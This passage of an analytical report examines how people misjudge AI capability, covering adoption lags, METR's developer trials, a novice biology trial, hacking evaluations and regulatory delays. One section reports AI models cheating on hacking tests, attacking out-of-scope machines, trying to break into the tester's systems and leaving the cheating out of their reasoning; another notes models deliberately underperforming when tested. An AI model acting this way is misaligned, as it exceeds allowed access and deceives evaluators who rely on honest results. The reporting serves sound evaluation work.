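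Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly one step in the work substitutes for another. More code is of limited use if the same number of people have to review and release it. A simplified version of their model has one automated step, with output $X$, and one human step, with output $H$. If the two matter equally and substitute for each other as poorly as the researchers estimate (an elasticity of 0.25), final output is

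$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1 and $H$ stays fixed, doubling $X$ raises final output by 21%, and making $X$ infinite raises it by only 26%. Past a certain point, even a huge improvement in AI's ability to write code would barely show in the final figures until the rest of the process changed.

AI's limits are also part of the explanation. Demirer told the business school's magazine that people have to do some of the later steps because AI isn't good at them (Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Some of the extra code may also be worth little. The share of new apps that hardly anyone uses has risen, but it isn't clear from the data whether those apps are poor or users just haven't found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which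 is a large part of the industry.

### How low use could keep beliefs low

Slow adoption may also help cause the mistaken belief that AI can't do the work, as well as seeming to support it. If few people hand whole jobs to AI, few of their colleagues see it succeed. Few then believe it can do the work, so few try it. In Rogers's terms, AI is easy to try but its results are hard to observe. Readers can't tell from a good report whether AI drafted it, and the person who handed it in may prefer not to say.

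In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass put imitation of this kind into a formula. If a share $u$ of people have already adopted something, the share who newly adopt it in a year is

$$(p + qu)(1-u)$$

where $p$ represents people who adopt on their own and $q$ the influence of those who already have. With $p$ at 1% and $q$ at 40%, 1% adopt in the first year and 1.4% in the second, but about 9% do in a year that starts with 30% already using it. So a lack of witnesses makes for a slow start but can't hold adoption down for good, because every new user is another possible witness. For people to stay stuck, something else has to happen as well. They might hide their use, for instance, or try AI once on a bad day and give up.

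The most direct evidence on the loop comes from Anthropic, which linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of their use in May and June 2026. People who more often handed over a task with little further input also thought AI could do a larger share of their work. Anthropic suggests either that delegating teaches people what AI can do or that people who already think AI is capable delegate more. The loop requires both. But the same pattern could appear without a loop, because people whose jobs suit AI would delegate more and correctly report that it can do more of their work. The survey also excluded anyone with fewer than five recorded sessions, although the loop mainly concerns people who hardly use AI.

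*Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews Anthropic conducted at 58 American companies that use Claude, points to other obstacles. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI系統做得出來卻推不動,Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), describes several cases in which a tool worked but went unused. At a law firm, a programmer took less than a week to build an agent that checked new cases for conflicts of interest. The agent moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who run the checks. The staff objected, and the firm went back to the old procedure. An accountant used AI to write a program for auditing pension contributions, a job that could take 80 hours. Colleagues liked the prototype, but months later the firm was still waiting for an outside contractor to build the official version.

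The people in these two stories had seen AI work and didn't doubt what it could do. Use stayed low for other reasons. That counts against the loop as a general explanation, though less than it might seem to, because Anthropic interviewed only its own customers. The sample couldn't have included a firm that had never bought an AI product because its managers thought the technology useless.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also plays down disbelief as an obstacle to adoption. After a meeting of finance executives at Davos in January 2026, she called deployment "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). But executives at Davos may not be typical either, and someone can be convinced that AI is important without knowing that it can now do a particular job. OpenAI's figures showing how few subscribers used its reasoning models are consistent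 with the loop, but a lack of interest would explain them just as well.

Anthropic's staff are about as well informed about AI as users can be, and they use it far more than staff at other firms do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Individual employees' output rose as they took up new tools. But even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. So when people know what AI can do, their use of it can rise a long way before human attention becomes the limit. It is harder to say how far other firms could follow, because Anthropic does an unusual amount of the kind of work that AI does best.

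### Why adopters may be right

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that slow adoption is mostly what to expect from sensible people. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own pace. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think benchmarks exaggerate how useful a model is because the tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. And caution has often proved justified where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that American hospitals adopted widely before an independent check found that it missed about two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.

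A little arithmetic supports them. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ minutes, AI gets it right with probability $p$, and checking the result takes $c$ minutes. If the check finds a mistake, the person does the task again by hand. Let $m$ be the extra chance, compared with a person's own work, that a mistake gets through, and $L$ the cost of such a mistake in minutes. Ignoring the price of the AI, the expected saving is

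$$pT - c - mL$$

If AI gets an hour-long task right nine times in ten and checking takes half an hour, it saves an average of 24 minutes, as long as no extra mistakes get through. If one time in a hundred a mistake does get through and takes 40 hours to fix, the average saving is zero, and a firm that turns the system down isn't wrong about AI. Liability can also discourage adoption, because a doctor or an accountant usually bears the cost $L$ of a mistake, rather than the company that sells the model. Epoch AI's workers reported that about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, although some of them may have been doing the work more thoroughly.

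Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seriously challenges anyone who explains low use by ignorance, but it doesn't justify the minister's conclusion. If firms have good reasons to adopt slowly even when AI can do the work, then $v$ is small, and the absence of a visible effect is weak evidence about what AI can do. It may be decent evidence about reliability, at least where firms have tried a system and dropped it, but that evidence goes out of date as the systems improve.

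In an essay that Willison (2026) quoted in February, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues instead that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of consumers who open it only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. Evans suspects that OpenAI talks about a gap between what models can do and what people do with them to avoid admitting that it lacks *product-market fit*, a product that many people clearly want. This is a fair objection to a company that blames its customers. But people who can't think of a use for AI may have none or may not know about the uses that exist, and message counts can't distinguish between the two. Evans also thinks that OpenAI wants advertising revenue partly so that it can give free users its most powerful models, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. If they get those models and still come back only twice a week, a lack of product-market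 fit will be a much more plausible explanation than ignorance.

### Telling ignorance from sound judgement

The easiest test is to ask people who don't use AI for a task how well they think it would do, and then have it do the task. Non-users whose estimates are accurate have other reasons for not using it. It would also help to know whether they have ever tried it. A firm that tested a current system for a month and dropped it is probably judging from experience, though perhaps of a bad setup, while a firm that has never tested one is more likely to be guessing.

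Economists have used experiments to study why firms don't adopt older technologies. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free advice on standard management practices, and productivity rose by 17% within a year. The owners hadn't adopted the practices earlier mainly because they hadn't heard of them or didn't believe they would be profitable. In Pakistan, David Atkin and colleagues gave football makers a new way to cut material that wasted less of it. Few firms used it, although it would have saved nearly all of them money. The cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, and the new method slowed them down at first. When the researchers offered workers a bonus for showing that they could use it, more firms adopted it. Better information for the owners would not have solved this problem or the law firm's.

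The same design would work for AI. Researchers could show one random group of accountants a current system working on their own files, offer another group insurance against its mistakes, and leave a third group alone. If the demonstration raised use and the increase lasted six months, many of those accountants must have underestimated the system. If the increase faded, they had probably been right about its value. If the insurance raised use and the demonstration didn't, the obstacle was the risk of mistakes.

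Profits are also evidence, but they take longer to appear. If ignorance is the main obstacle, firms that use AI heavily should become more profitable than similar firms that don't. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents reported any gain in earnings, so a firm that has held back has little reason yet to think it made a mistake. However, early adopters at the bottom of a J-curve would also have little gain to report.

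## Where observers overestimate AI instead

Experienced programmers can use AI for many hours and still overestimate how much time it saves them. The best evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, whose result surprised even the participants.

### METR's trials with programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models between February and June 2025. The table converts the average results into minutes for a task that takes an hour without AI.

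| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Predictions by experts in economics and machine learning | 37 |
| Programmers' predictions | 46 |
| Programmers' estimates afterwards | 48 |
| Measured time | 71 |

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, but afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The 88 outside experts were even less accurate, although they had details of the study's design and were offered cash for accuracy. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few programmers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with or without AI, so they seem to have misjudged only the difference AI made.

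This was an error about the present, but not necessarily about capability. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of such a fix alone, though it left out tests or documentation that the projects required. A programmer could therefore be right that the model could write most of the code but wrong that using it would save time. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The researchers warned that AI might well save time on a new project or in unfamiliar code.

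The 19% figure is for tools that are now well over a year old. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the returning programmers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

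The real gain was probably larger, because the programmers who expected most from AI were the least willing to give it up for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected a large one. That fits METR's suspicion that AI would have helped most with the missing tasks.

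METR has since tried other methods. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours. Newer models evidently help more, but nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the total gain over unaided work is still unknown.

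Programmers' estimates have grown much faster than the measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, since much of what AI speeds up is work they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR looked closely at the seven highest claims, all of ten times or more. It could see public work by two of these respondents and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been better calibrated, or may have given an old result too much weight.

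### Forecasts about novices in a laboratory

Forecasts for a biology trial were also too optimistic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

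| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's designers were also too optimistic, planning for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

The median forecast for the AI group was five times the actual figure, but part of that error was unrelated to AI, because the forecasters also overestimated novices working without it. It is less clear that they overestimated how much AI helped. Only four people succeeded with AI and five without, so chance could easily have hidden a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range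 from 0.74 to 2.62. The overall median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, which implies a factor of 2.25, high but within that range. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the worst, yet they imply a factor of 1.3, the closest to the pooled estimate.

Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. Some of the optimism in both trials may therefore reflect this general tendency rather than particular faith in AI.

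Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the novices with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. So people who lack contact with AI don't always underrate it. The programmers in METR's trial kept their high opinion of AI despite many hours of use, perhaps because eleven lost minutes are harder to notice than a failed experiment.

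### High test scores and little help

Biology experts in the earlier forecasting study had put AI's match with a top team of virologists on a written test after 2030, and it happened within months. It may seem odd that experts expect too little of AI on a test and too much of it in a laboratory, but a good score is only one of the things a novice needs. Let $a$ be the chance that the model can give the right advice, $q$ the chance that the novice asks for it properly and recognises it, and $h$ the chance that the novice can then carry it out. If all three are necessary and independent, the chance of success is

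$$a \times q \times h$$

If $q$ is 50% and $h$ is 20%, a model that raises $a$ from 50% to 90% raises the chance of success only from 5% to 9%. In a group of 77 people, that is about three extra successes, which a trial of this size would probably not detect. A forecaster who underrates $a$ and gives little thought to $q$ and $h$ can be too pessimistic about the test and too optimistic about the trial.

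Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The novices who used AI most did no better on the one task with enough successes to compare, so more use alone didn't help, though better training or software might have. The trial measured what untrained people got from the models in one setup, and the researchers say it shouldn't be used to estimate the worst that frontier AI could enable.

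### What makes a model look better than it is

Test scores are too high when a model has seen the questions in training. If a model remembers the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and gets a share $p$ of the others right, its score is

$$c + (1-c)\,p$$

A model that would get half of a set of new questions right scores 60% on a test if it has memorized a fifth of the answers. Memorization can also inflate the results of experiments with users. In a well-known 2023 study, programmers finished a task 56% faster with AI, but the task was to write a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues note that the training data probably contained many similar programs.

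Models can also cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers capture-the-flag hacking tests, in which a model must follow rules and attack only certain targets. AISI had a language model search the test records for violations and found that every model checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some looked for the solution online, and others attacked computers that weren't part of the test. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

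Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. More capable models didn't cheat more often, although they may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

A model's attempt to cheat inflates its score only if the attempt works and nobody notices. AISI reads the records by hand before it publishes and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. Testers who don't check are more likely to report abilities that a model lacks. When testers do catch a model cheating, they still don't know whether it could have solved the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model.

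Company publicity can mislead even when the numbers are correct. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this might mean for their output as researchers. If coding used to take half their time and AI sped up nothing else, a standard economic model gives

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

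The gain falls to around 2 times if AI's code is also nearly twice as wordy as a person's and the speed-up is mostly on less important code. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so even 2.8 times the research output might mean progress only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate for researchers' output is 2.5 times, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. But under any of these assumptions, a reader who took "eight times the code" to mean eight times the progress would greatly overestimate the progress.

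Independent checks help less when the company controls the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included.

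### The claims about Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to *exploit* them (turn a known flaw into a working attack). It considered the model too dangerous for general release, so most outsiders had only the company's examples to go on. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that people couldn't evaluate the model themselves and that the role of human helpers was unclear. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about the model, later put the odds that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

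By June there was enough public evidence to judge the two claims separately. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty range is wide, from three to 13 months, but the claim about exploiting flaws held up. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports an improvement over earlier models.

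Some sceptics who thought they were resisting hype were underestimating Mythos Preview because they relied on misleading test results. A few benchmarks had tested an early version that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. On others, the best models already scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

The claim about finding flaws was harder to assess. Among 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was about 3.6 times the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, spending 3.6 times as much on an older model would have produced the same increase. Earlier models were already good at this work. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had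 already examined.

Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that its advantage over older models on the same budget was unclear. The model was more clearly better at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious, which saves human reviewers time. An observer who believed both of Anthropic's claims in April was right about one but had too little evidence for the other.

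### Which errors people remember

People who collect examples of experts underestimating AI will find plenty, partly because such stories are memorable. Suppose that out of 100 judgements about AI, 20 are too low, 20 are too high and 60 are about right. If people retell 80% of the underestimates, 30% of the overestimates and almost none of the accurate judgements, listeners will hear 16 stories of underestimates and six of overestimates. They'll conclude that nearly three-quarters of errors are underestimates, although the real share is half.

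Known errors in forecasts of dates are also a biased sample, because underestimates of progress come to light sooner than overestimates. If someone predicts in 2025 that AI will reach a milestone in 2031, and it does so within months, the forecast is immediately known to be too late. If the milestone takes until 2040, nobody can be sure that the forecast was too early until 2031 has passed. In 2026, every known error among forecasts for 2031 is therefore an underestimate of progress. The famous result on the virology test is an error of this kind, which is a reason not to generalise from it.

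What people remember can also favour the sceptics. The slowdown in METR's trial was a surprise, and news of it spread widely. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* assumes that every reader remembers it, but its author had only just come across the February follow-up. Some who found the follow-up misread it. Bowley's *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that some posts presented the 18% speed-up as an established gain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, makes the opposite mistake and describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged. The two figures are similar in size, but the first was a 19% slowdown and the second an 18% speed-up.

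A fairer count would use a list of questions with fixed dates, written before anyone knew the answers, and score all of them. The laboratory forecasts and the 2021 forecasts of benchmark scores meet this standard, and together they include both overestimates and underestimates.

### The direction of error by type of claim

Observers can easily overestimate AI's economic effects if they judge by its performance on single tasks, as the small rise in software releases on GitHub showed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern at 718 firms, where colleagues took longer to review code written with AI agents and sent more of it back.

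| Type of claim | Usual direction of error | Present or future |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Too low in most forecasts; reported scores can be too high if models cheat or know the questions | Mostly future |
| Tasks AI completes alone | Too low for software tasks that a computer can check; often too high for work that needs judgement | Both |
| Help to a human user | Too high in the 2025 trials | Present for the programmers, forecasts for the novices |
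| Economic effect | Too high in the short run if people infer it from single tasks | Both |

The entry for tasks AI completes alone is the least settled. ErnestScribbler found that METR's time horizons rise by 28% to 47% after accounting for people who tried a task and failed, so the published figures may be too low even for software. The weakness in judgement is also shrinking. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff rated the best AI-designed evaluations "clearly below the bar" a year ago and "borderline above the bar" now.

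The entry on help to users is the most likely to be out of date, because both trials tested models from 2025. Repeating METR's trial with current models would show whether programmers still overestimate the time they save, but it would need programmers willing to do half their work without AI.

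## Effects on risk assessment and on the timing of regulation

Someone with an outdated picture of AI can be an excellent judge of epidemics or computer networks and still misjudge how dangerous AI is. A risk estimate combines a belief about what AI can do with beliefs about the harm that would follow. Let $p$ be the probability that AI has some dangerous ability, $r_1$ the risk of a disaster if it does, and $r_0$ the risk if it doesn't. The overall risk is

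$$R = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$$

A present-capability error enters this sum through $p$, and good judgement about $r_1$ and $r_0$ does nothing to correct it.

### From a wrong belief to a wrong risk estimate

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biology experts, the median respondent put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test. Suppose an official accepts both figures, and AI already has the ability, but the official thinks there is only a 5% chance that it does. The official's estimate is then

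$$0.05 \times 1.5\% + 0.95 \times 0.3\% = 0.36\%$$

Given the official's own view of the danger, the correct estimate is 1.5%, about four times as high. An adviser could correct the official's estimate just by showing the test result, without teaching the official anything about epidemics.

| Probability the official gives to the ability | Estimated annual risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36% |
| 25% | 0.60% |
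| 50% | 0.90% |
| 100% | 1.50% |

These numbers are only an illustration. Survey medians don't have to combine this way, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. The 0.3% in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is also a forecast of the overall risk, not of the risk without the ability, so it already includes some chance that AI would do this well. Someone who put the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk with the ability at 1.5% couldn't consistently give the ability more than a 20% chance, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%.

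An expert who learns that AI has passed the test also doesn't have to move their estimate all the way to 1.5%. If the result came five years earlier than expected, the test may have been easier than it looked, or less closely related to making a virus. That is a sensible reason to lower $r_1$, but experts can also use it to avoid changing their minds, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which they are doing.

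The error does more damage when officials decide whether a safeguard is worth having. The experts in the same survey thought that if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the annual risk would be 1.25%, and that two safeguards would bring it down to 0.4%. Nobody has shown that AI can do this. But suppose it could, and an official gave that only a 5% chance. The safeguards would really reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, while the official would expect a reduction of

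$$0.05 \times 0.85 \approx 0.04$$

points, assuming they do nothing useful if the ability is absent. That is a twentieth of the true benefit. The estimate of overall risk was too low only by a factor of four, because part of the risk exists with or without AI and the official counted that part correctly. An official can therefore be moderately worried about epidemics and see almost no reason to pay for protection against AI.

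### Treating a lower bound as a ceiling

Companies and regulators often have to decide whether a model's capabilities have passed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, and their evidence is usually a test score. The score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Anyone who concludes that a model is below the threshold because it scored below it is treating the score as an upper bound.

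The testers themselves often warn against this. The AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post, that it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task so that it can compare new results with old ones, and that the results therefore understate what the models can do. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The figure is useful for tracking progress but is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

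The usual remedy is to leave a margin by acting while the score is still some way below the threshold. Suppose a regulator wants strict safeguards on any model that can handle eight-hour hacking tasks. On AISI's capability curves, the best models reach about 2 hours with a small token budget and 14 with a large one, so a small-budget test would let them through. The regulator could allow for this by lowering the threshold by a factor of seven. Models also improve between tests, so if the regulator tests every six months and task length doubles every 4.7 months, the margin has to grow by another factor of $2^{6/4.7}$, or 2.4. The combined factor is 17, which means the safeguards would have to start at a measured time horizon of 28 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 measured 16 minutes, less than one doubling below that threshold.

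Companies would object to such a low trigger, with some reason, because it would catch many models that are far below eight hours. Testing with the large budget removes the factor of seven and raises the trigger to about three hours and 20 minutes. Better tests would therefore greatly benefit both the companies and the regulator.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included an explicit safety margin. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities each time *effective compute* (the amount of calculation in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning level low enough that a model at that level would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because this gap was larger than the interval between tests, a model should trigger the warning before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic has since rewritten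 the policy.

Companies can also leave a margin by adding safeguards unless their tests rule out a dangerous ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several companies did this in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI did the same for hacking before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its highest risk level, "Critical", covers models that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The model did well enough in early tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out this ability, so it tested its safeguards more heavily.

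AISI's later results support the Critical rating, so OpenAI was right not to wait for proof. The biology case is less clear, because the laboratory trial with novices found little benefit from mid-2025 models. That doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because a company that acts whenever it can't honestly rule out a danger will quite often act against dangers that turn out not to exist.

Margins are also reliable only if the model is trying to do well when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become better at telling tests from real use, and that some have deliberately done worse when tested in experiments. A margin calculated from past differences between small and large budgets does not protect against deliberate underperformance.

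### Eight months of hacking tests

AISI's tests from April to December 2026 show how quickly a careful official assessment can go out of date. The tests use *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model must break into and take over without help.

| Published in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to finish the range called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It fails a second range, Cooling Tower. |
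| End of April | GPT-5.5 finishes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. |
| December 1 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finish Zero Energy, a new and much harder range, in every completed run. |

In April, AISI could say that no model had finished Cooling Tower. By May, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished it, but the model's name had not changed. A briefing that gave the model's exact name, as good practice requires, but not its version would have been wrong within weeks.

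AISI's estimate of the speed of progress also soon proved too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

In April AISI also said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because its ranges had few defences. It created Zero Energy to test models against better security. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and nobody planted a way in. OpenAI's models beat it the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying his staff had expected the range to last much longer.

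That was mainly a wrong forecast by people who test frontier models professionally. It may also have been partly a mistake about what existing models could do. AISI had published other tests of GPT-6 Astra in late September, so a model that could beat the range may well have existed before the range was finished.

Four results on three different networks don't give a rate of progress, and AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is. The December result is also limited by the test conditions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, though it might have succeeded with more time or tokens. The question AISI left open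 in April is therefore only partly answered, in that the newest models can get through good defences when no one is responding to the attack.

### Five delays between an ability and a rule

Rules on an AI ability usually take effect only after a model acquires the ability, someone demonstrates it, and policymakers come to believe it exists and draft the rules. These delays add up, and AI keeps improving throughout. By the lag formula, the length of tasks that AI can do grows about sixfold in 18 months even if it doubles only every seven months.

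A company can restrict access to an ability before outsiders know that the ability exists. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and offered it only to selected organisations, so the restriction was in force on the day the public heard of the model. The restriction did not apply to other companies, and 23 days later, on April 30, Willison pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable at finding security flaws and that anyone could already use it. On June 9 Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

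Safeguards still limit what people can do with a publicly released model. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are harder to control because users can remove the safeguards and the maker can't recall the files. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a July study in which the best recent open-weight models did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If the shorter lag held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because it didn't know whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps in capability. With either lag, a restriction by one company gives everyone else months to prepare, at most.

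Governments can move fairly quickly if they settle for voluntary commitments. On September 16 the advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's incidents with AI agents, asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. On September 29 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In early December the White House said six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

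Companies must hire an auditor within about three months of the accord, which is very fast for a government. But hiring an auditor is only a start, and this first deadline falls a month before the minimum standards are due. The accord also omits the letter's most insistent request, which was for the government to set rules that companies must follow.

Binding rules take much longer. On November 19, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office published an outline of AI safety legislation by Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and by early December the three had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it as one of the two strongest bills so far. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed it the week the draft appeared, those measures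 would have taken effect around June 2028.

Congress won't pass a federal AI law quickly. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft on June 4 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By December, Trahan had revised the bill into the FRONTIER Act, which left stronger state laws alone, but neither version had become law.

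Much of the delay has causes other than ignorance about AI. Agencies need time to hire staff, companies need time to comply, and a legislator who knows exactly what GPT-6.2 Astra can do may still vote against a bill on other grounds. An outdated picture of AI adds directly to the third delay, between demonstration and belief. It can also lengthen the drafting if committee members base their arguments on models from different years. Nobody has measured how much of the total delay is due to outdated views of AI.

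### Two versions of the same dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments could easily change its course but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads.

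The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a narrower version of this problem, which it calls the *evidence dilemma*. Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, especially if AI improves suddenly. The 2026 edition adds that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

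Waiting is risky for different reasons in the two versions. For Collingridge, the problem is that a technology becomes harder to change the longer people build their lives around it, as when a hospital organises its work around one AI system. In the evidence dilemma, the problem is mainly that the harm may come before the proof, as when a criminal gets a capable hacking model before companies have fixed their software. Slow adoption reduces dependence but does little to prevent this second kind of harm, since a few criminals are enough to cause it.

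Errors about what AI can already do make both versions worse. A government can choose well between acting early and acting late only if it knows roughly how far AI has advanced. An official who thinks AI can do only what it could two years ago will believe there is still time to gather evidence, even though some of that evidence has already been published.

### The case for waiting, and the replies

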